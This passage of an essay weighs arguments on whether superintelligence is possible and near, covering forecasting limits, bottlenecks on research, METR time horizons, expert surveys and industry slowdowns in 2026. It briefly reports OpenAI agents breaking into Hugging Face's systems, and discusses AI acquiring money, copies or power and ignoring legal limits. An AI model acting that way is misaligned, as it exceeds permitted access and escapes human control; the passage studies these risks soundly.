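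*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that this last claim is true by definition, since it counts any improvement in AI as an improvement in the people who use it. In chess, Kasparov argued for years after Deep Blue's victory that a person working with a program could beat the best program playing alone. By about 2013, according to the reply, the person had stopped adding anything. Under the claim's definition, the person and program together are still as strong as the program, as long as the person plays whatever move it recommends. But the program then makes all the decisions, and the warnings about superintelligence are about who or what makes them.

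Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Deutsch, has also argued against equating intelligence with power, because the world's most powerful people aren't the cleverest. *AI is not normal technology* accepts this but points out that powerful people hire clever people. An AI could likewise hire people if it had the money, or run more copies of itself if it had the computers.

### Is forecasting already near its limit?

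Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines can far surpass people at chess, but they think few real tasks are like it. They say that in many other tasks some error is unavoidable because events are partly random, and that trained people are already close to that minimum. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments described earlier didn't directly test the second prediction.

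Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the unavoidable error. When the true chance is 70%, even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average. A forecaster who says 60% scores 0.22, so being ten percentage points out adds only 0.01 to the score.

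The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test that compares language models with people. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, where lower is better. In 2026, *AI is not normal technology* used the institute's figures to report that models had overtaken the median member of the public and were about 20% behind the superforecasters. That gap is about one year of progress at recent rates. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters by mid-2027, whereas in October 2025 it had projected late 2026.

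On these figures, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds. Their explanation for it, that people are near the limit, is harder to test, and we will learn little about it until the models match the superforecasters. If the models' scores then stop improving at around 0.08, the explanation is probably right for questions of this kind. If they reach 0.06 on the same questions, the superforecasters' scores must have included at least 0.02 of avoidable error, equivalent to being off by 14 percentage points on every question.

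Scott Alexander has argued that people are unlikely to be at the limit of forecasting accuracy, because evolution never selected them for the ability to forecast accurately. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trained forecasters owe their skill to data, training and tools, and that the limit rises when, for example, polling improves. They think forecasting takes so little computation that a good team with simple software can already extract nearly all the information in the data.

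That explains how people could have got close to the limit, but it isn't evidence that they have. *AI is not normal technology* gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where accuracy had stalled at around 40% until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The scientists stuck at 40% had data, training and computers too. Elections may still be different, because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, whereas a candidate may lose over a scandal that nobody could have foreseen.

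### What else a project needs

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took an idea from economics to think about this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots achieves little. In the same way, one can ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a project would achieve if the people or machines working on it were cleverer and everything else stayed the same. Amodei lists five things that can hold a project back however intelligent they are:

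- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments are slow to change.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computing has the physical limits described earlier.

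He then imagines millions of copies of a system that is cleverer than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they could speed up biology tenfold, doing 50 to 100 years' worth in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that they could do 100 years' worth in one year, because experiments and new equipment need several rounds of trial and error.

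Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, expects as much as a tenfold gain because he thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make them, which suggests skill more than luck, and many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. That example was chosen with hindsight, though. Biologists have also noticed many oddities that led nowhere, and nobody has counted how many of those a cleverer researcher would have wasted time on.

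Others think Amodei expects too little. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubts anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. The same discussion quotes a footnote in which Amodei says AI will keep getting smarter but other factors will eventually limit the effect. He agrees that many bottlenecks will loosen in time. For example, AI might develop tests on cells in a dish that replace experiments on live animals.

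### One drug, stage by stage

Medicine shows which delays better thinking can shorten. The table uses round, invented but realistic figures for a drug meant to prevent second heart attacks. The third column gives the time that would remain if all the thinking and paperwork were instant.

| Stage | Years now | Years left | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a molecule | 4 | 1 | Making molecules and testing them on cells |
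| Animal tests | 1.5 | 1 | Dosing animals for months and looking for harm |
| Phase 1, dozens of volunteers | 1 | 0.5 | Raising the dose step by step |
| Phase 2, hundreds of patients | 2 | 1 | Finding patients and following them |
| Phase 3, thousands of patients | 3 | 2 | Waiting to see who has a heart attack |
| Regulators' review | 1 | 0 | Nothing, if regulators let machines do the checking |
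| Total | 12.5 | 5.5 | |

Even infinitely fast thinking would make the process only 2.3 times as fast. But a more intelligent system could also come up with a better drug, which would change how much testing the drug needs. For a standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²,

where *p* is the average risk across the two groups and *d* is the difference between them. Suppose 10% of untreated patients have another heart attack within two years. If the drug cuts this to 9%, the trial needs about 13,800 patients in each group. If the drug cuts it to 5%, about 440 are enough. A company that still recruited 13,800 in each group for the better drug could expect to see the benefit within a month, provided the drug worked straight away.

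The COVID vaccines support Amodei's claim that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The vaccines worked very well, and their trials were quick. Moderna drew on years of earlier research and settled on the design of its vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Nearly all the time from then until US regulators authorised it that December went on testing and manufacturing. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved the vaccines in about two months, and that a very effective drug might take about a year from start to finish.

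Some of the waiting would remain. If a drug damages the liver after five years of use, a one-month trial won't reveal it. Researchers could avoid the wait if they had a blood test that reliably predicted the damage, but someone would first have to follow patients for years to find out whether the test was reliable.

A system with better judgment could also produce more drugs, even if each one took just as long to develop. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If the system chose candidates so well that only half failed, the same number of trials would yield five times as many successful drugs.

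### Chaos, hard problems and missing data

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every *D* days, a forecast that starts with an error *e* stays useful until the error reaches some limit *E*, which takes

D × log₂(E ÷ e) days.

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If the temperatures fed into the forecast are wrong by 0.1°C and it stops being useful once the error reaches 3.2°C, the forecast is useful for five doublings, or ten days. Measurements ten times as precise would add 6.6 days, and measurements a million times as precise would add only 40. Real forecasts would probably gain less. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. If so, each improvement in precision adds less time than the one before, and forecasting the weather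 more than a few weeks ahead may be impossible at any level of precision.

Small pushes can have large effects in a chaotic system, so somebody who can act on the system has an advantage over somebody who can only watch it. In the early 1980s NASA steered a spacecraft past the Moon several times and on to a comet with very little fuel. The controllers didn't need to predict the whole path precisely from the start, because they could keep measuring the spacecraft's position and correcting its course.

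Other problems are hard because there are too many possibilities to check. The best-known example is finding the shortest route that visits every town on a map and returns to the start. Every known method that guarantees the shortest route can take exponentially longer as the number of towns grows. But a good route is usually enough, so this is little obstacle in practice. For a map of 1.9 million of the world's towns and villages, researchers have found a route that is provably within 0.05% of the shortest. A superintelligence could therefore shorten that route by at most 0.05%.

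Approximation doesn't help break codes, because a key that is nearly right is useless. A 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a billion billion a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A cleverer attacker would look for a mistake in the software or persuade an employee to hand over the key.

An attacker can get round the problem in these ways because somebody already knows the key. Cleverness helps much less when nobody has the information. Amodei doubts that superintelligent particle physicists would do drastically better than today's, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Genewein and colleagues warn that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

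### Why a modest lead might be enough

In a contest, a slight advantage can decide who gets everything, whereas in work without an opponent, such as drug design, a slightly better designer gets slightly better drugs. Suppose one side in a long rivalry has a 55% chance of winning each encounter, independently of the others. It has an 84% chance of winning most of 101 encounters, and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. If the winner of each encounter also gains money or territory that helps in the next one, its lead grows even faster. A trader or a general with slightly better forecasts could therefore gain a great deal, even if there is little room to forecast better than the best people do.

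Resources can outweigh an advantage in intelligence. The best chess program would lose to a grandmaster if it had to start without its queen and both rooks. An AI system that began with no money, allies or equipment would have a similar handicap.

The broader case for large effects comes from human history. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cites Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon copper mine as examples of control over the environment that no other species has come near. He thinks our ability to plan, learn, communicate and cooperate is central to explaining this control, along with the culture and technology we inherit. *AI is not normal technology* makes a similar point against Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that technology itself came from intelligence.

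Carlsmith himself calls the argument from other species "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A person without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many places, because human power also depends on inherited knowledge. An AI system wouldn't need generations to build up that knowledge, because it can start with nearly everything people have written down. But people have far more control over how they build AI than chimpanzees had over human evolution.

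The two sides draw their examples from different kinds of task. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly use tasks where luck, scarce data or other people's decisions limit the result, such as forecasting elections or practising law. Their critic's main examples are chess, proteins and mathematical proofs, where a right answer exists and someone can check it. Carlsmith points to what whole societies have achieved over centuries. The tasks he thinks would give an AI system power include research and engineering, which often resemble the critic's examples. They also include military and political strategy, where the evidence is as poor as in forecasting and an opponent is trying to win.

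Of Amodei's five limits, a machine could ignore only the one set by people. A system that doesn't respect the law could skip a drug trial rather than wait for the drug to be approved. So estimates of how slowly AI will deliver benefits may be poor guides to how slowly it could do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the system, so that it can't remove them by improving its own design. But people have to keep those limits in place. *AI is not normal technology* points out that the Pentagon has asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's most advanced model for "all lawful purposes". If people give an AI system more equipment, money and authority, it has less to achieve through intelligence alone.

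## Do these premises show that such AI is near?

Harris's three premises don't show that superintelligence is near, because they were as true in 1950 as they are today. Brains were already physical systems that processed information, people were improving their computers and would keep doing so, and human ability was no closer to the limit than it is now. Yet the fastest computers then could do only a few thousand additions a second, and anyone who had concluded that superintelligence was near would have been wrong. To show that it is near now, one needs evidence that didn't exist in 1950.

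### Does the rate of progress matter?

Harris doesn't claim that superintelligence is near. He told his audience that "the rate of progress doesn't matter", because any progress would eventually be enough. He also called it a non sequitur to say that people needn't worry because superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, since nobody knows how long it will take to make such machines safe. Borrowing an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said that people would start preparing at once if aliens announced that they would land in 50 years.

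The analogy works well if the machines are 50 years away, but poorly if they are 500 years away. If the preparations take 60 years and the machines arrive in 50, people are already late. If the machines arrive in 500, people can leave most of the work to later generations, who will know much more about what they are preparing for.

The pace also affects whether superintelligence ever arrives. Harris allows that something could interrupt the work. Suppose a catastrophe or a permanent ban has a 0.1% chance of ending it each year. The work then has a 95% chance of finishing if it takes another 50 years, but a 37% chance if it takes another 1,000.

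Harris's warning about an arms race also depends on how fast AI improves. He says a country six months ahead of its rivals would be 500,000 years ahead, because his imagined machine does 20,000 years of thinking a week. If AI improved as steadily as chess programs did after they overtook people, a six-month lead would be worth about 23 rating points, enough to score 53% against the rival.

### Critics who think it is possible but not near

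In 2016 the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in *Should we be afraid of AI?* that truly intelligent machines are logically possible but utterly implausible. He wrote that nobody had any idea how to begin building one, partly because we understand our own brains so poorly. Neuroscientists still can't explain how a brain thinks, but AI developers have made a lot of progress without knowing this. Floridi now describes language models as acting without intelligence, which leaves open how much they will be able to do.

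In the same year, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of a leading AI society when they expected superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. The ten years ended in 2026, and few researchers think superintelligence has arrived. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey by the publication Cybernews, in which 5.9% of 103 researchers said it already exists. Etzioni's respondents therefore seem to have been right about the first decade. Most of them also ruled out the years up to 2041, and it is too early to check that forecast.

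In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned against inferring general competence from a single performance. A program of the time could label a photograph as showing people playing frisbee in a park, but it couldn't say what shape a frisbee is, how far someone can throw one, or whether a person can eat one. Today's models can label the photograph and answer all three questions.

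Brooks has done better on robots. In January 2018 he predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi would take passengers between any two places they chose, even within a limited part of one big American city. Waymo now comes very close to offering such a service in several cities, although Brooks notes that remote staff help its cars when they get stuck. He also expected no robot that seemed as intelligent as a dog before 2048, and nobody has built one yet.

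Today's best-known critics mostly argue that language models are the wrong kind of system. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In talks in 2025 he compared the text they are trained on with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, roughly as much as all the text that a large language model learns from. LeCun infers that people learn most of what they know about the world from their senses, and that text can't replace sensory experience. But children born blind also grow up intelligent, so most of that visual data can't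 be essential to intelligence.

However, LeCun doesn't predict a very long wait. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. Someone can think that present methods will fail and still expect better ones soon. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of the researchers said that human-level AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that it already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% gave both answers. The survey set a fairly high bar for human-level AI, the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

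Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy and abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that test scores accurately reflect AI models' abilities. In 2025 she and her colleagues gave AI models simple grid puzzles and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. When the puzzles were presented as text, the best models' answers were about as accurate as people's, but their rules relied on superficial features of the grids more often than people's did. A model that relies on such features may fail when they change. The experiment shows a weakness in models from 2025, but not how long developers will need to fix it.

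At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a co-author of the reply to Chen and colleagues, bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. AI now seems able to do one of them, turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it is close to doing another, learning the basics of a new video game within hours. A third, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, looks much harder. In September 2026 Marcus also disputed that Astra is AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

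The lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi makes a more sweeping objection in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). He accepts that the material doesn't matter but lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. He argues that scaling up present systems can't meet them all, because progress on one doesn't carry over to the others. Models trained mainly to predict text have improved at mathematics, programming and persuasion together, which is some evidence against him, though he could answer that none of these is among the requirements that matter.

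### What a case for nearness has to add

An argument that such AI is near needs measured trends in what goes into AI and in what AI can do, and a reason to expect both to continue for long enough. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, is an example. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Alexander thinks AI is already clever enough in one sense, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. But it gets confused, loses track of its situation and can't work alone for long, and he thinks these weaknesses are holding it back but shrinking at a measurable rate. He adds a separate delay between the existence of such AI and its doing half of those jobs, with an even chance that this takes less than ten years.

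The trend in resources is the easier one to measure. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and calculate that it could be 1,000 times larger by the end of the decade. They stress that nobody knows how much this would increase ability. If each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount of ability, a 1,000-fold increase would add three times that amount, but if ability grows in proportion to compute, it would become 1,000 times greater. They also think present methods could reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.

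Spending will probably be the first part of this growth to slow. If it kept multiplying by 2.5 each year, it would be almost 100 times larger after five years. Big technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so their spending would exceed the yearly output of the United States. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing around 2028, which could slow progress more than he assumes if better algorithms depend on more computing. Recursive self-improvement could speed progress up, but he doesn't know how fast it will go and doubts that anyone else does.

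*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, claims there is a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, based partly on how quickly AI has improved. The best language models of 2019 were barely coherent. Those of early 2023 were fluent but did little better than guesswork on hard science questions, and their successors soon outscored people with doctorates. This progress was rapid, but we can't extrapolate from descriptions like "barely coherent" and "fluent" to predict when the next stage will come.

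### How long a task can AI finish?

METR has produced the measure that forecasters use most. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve like

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

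In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview the next month. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which cut recent values by up to 20%, and later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

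The table shows when the horizon would reach a working month and a working year at each rate, starting from 16 hours in March 2026.

| Doubling time | One month of work (167 hours) | One year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4.2 months | May 2027 | August 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |

All these dates are near, but METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, which include too few long ones. If models complete nearly all the tasks, METR can tell that the horizon is long but not how long. Making more long tasks is slow and expensive, because somebody has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. So the measurements are least reliable in the range that matters for whole jobs, which the trend has now reached.

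A model's measured horizon may also overstate the length of the real tasks it can do. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and mostly with automatic scoring, and real work often has neither. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was good enough to use without changes. Newer models are much better, but a measured horizon of 16 hours could still correspond to a shorter one in an office. If the gap between the two stayed constant, it would only delay the dates in the table. For example, if models needed a measured horizon four times as long to do the same real work, the delay would be two doublings, or between six and 14 months.

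Brooks's 2017 essay shows how such tables can mislead. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled roughly every year and reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have brought it to 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone that year had 256. The doubling stopped because customers had no use for that much storage in a pocket, not because engineers had reached a physical limit. Companies have much stronger reasons to want AI that can work for a month, so a lack of demand is unlikely to end this trend, but a shortage of chips, electricity or suitable training tasks might.

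### One number for many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has a wider base than METR's tasks. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, so models released three years apart have often taken few of the same ones. Epoch treats a model's score on a benchmark as depending on the difference between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It then finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, the shared test links them.

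The best score on this index rose from about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch calculates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and estimates the recent rate at 14 or 15 points a year.

The index shows that progress has been fast, but not how much further there is to go. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 points to one model and 150 to another, and no score marks human-level AI, let alone superintelligence. Companies also try to do well on the tests. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam drew a different conclusion, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra, close to the earlier rate, so it gives no clear sign yet that AI's growing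 share of AI research has sped up progress. Steady progress at this rate would still support a forecast of a few years if the human level isn't far above Astra's.

### How long from human level to far above it?

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom also asked experts how likely it was that, within two years and within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence being developed, there would be a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

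AI Impacts has asked a similar question since 2016. As worded in the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, then estimate the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within 30 years. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports the 2016 and 2022 answers.

| Survey | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
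|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The typical expert therefore thinks that superintelligence will probably follow human-level AI, but not quickly. This favours the third reading of "implies" over the second. The medians barely changed between 2016 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

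The definitions make the answers less informative than they look. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines would already meet or nearly meet Yudkowsky and Soares's standard for superintelligence, so the question leaves out most of the distance between a typical person's ability and superintelligence. AI Impacts also defines "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine that did every job slightly better than people at a thousandth of the price would therefore count as vastly better, although its thinking might be only slightly better than ours.

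The researchers were more confident that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. Their median chance of this was 20% within two years and 80% within 30, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same figures for the 2016 round. Their answers are consistent if large numbers of roughly human-level machines could transform research without being vastly better than people. They were divided on the narrower claim that AI doing nearly all research would make progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2023, 29% called the argument likely or quite likely to be right, and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found a similar division in interviews with 25 leading researchers.

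### When do forecasters expect human-level AI?

AI Impacts repeated its question about dates in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the year by which researchers as a group saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The estimate moved 17 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys.

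Researchers in the 2024 round gave 2098 when asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation. The difference makes little sense, because if a machine can do every task better than people, it can also do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such differences as a known weakness of expert surveys, along with the possibility that the people who enter a field are those most optimistic about it. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the result also depends on how analysts combine the answers. They fit a curve to each person's few estimates and then merge the curves. In a simpler example, if three people name 2035, 2045 and 2100, the median is 2045 and the mean is 2060.

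Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said in late 2025 that he expected AGI around 2030. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for a "first general AI system", which has to pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that set a much higher bar by requiring AI to beat nine in ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

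| Forecast | What AI has to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Pass several fixed tests | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Reach AGI | About 2030 |
| Metaculus | Pass harder tests, including assembling a model car | 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters | Beat 90% of professionals in non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
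| Expert panel | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Be able to do every occupation | 2098 |

Different definitions account for only part of this spread. The institute's dates also assume that such AI will exist before 2100. Its experts gave that an 80% chance, so they gave such AI only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of existing by 2050, and the year with an even chance is later. The question also asked whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as whether it exists. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records a correction to an earlier report on the same panel over this kind of wording. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the scenario of rapid progress by 2030, and the report had presented this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. Someone can be certain that 23% of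 a panel will hold a view and still think the view is almost certainly wrong.

People who build AI expect it sooner than other people do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff see new models before the public does, but they also chose to work at an AI company, and many of them own part of it. AI Impacts' sample, by contrast, probably includes too few company researchers, because they publish less than they used to.

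The surveys' record somewhat favours the earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and AI Impacts' respondents have moved their date closer in every round. If forecasters expect to revise their dates in one direction, they should do so now. But AI does best on benchmarks, and Kokotajlo's own date moved about two years later between the spring and late autumn of 2025.

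### Slowing down on purpose

Nearly all these forecasts leave out a deliberate slowdown. AI Impacts tells its respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". AI companies deliberately slowed down several times in 2026, although Harris had said in 2016 that there was "no brake to pull".

In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told his staff he was open to doing so, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article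 on Insider.gr. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

Researchers have also become more willing to slow down. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so the size of the change is uncertain.

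A two-week pause delays a forecast date by about two weeks, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of the forecasts. Kokotajlo and five co-authors have proposed a much longer slowdown. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want AI companies to be more open about their work and to slow their research, so that developing superintelligence takes "maybe a decade or so". That would delay it by more than the difference between the dates implied by the fastest and slowest rates in the table of METR's trend. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, and the faster it believed AI was improving, the more it would think it had to lose.
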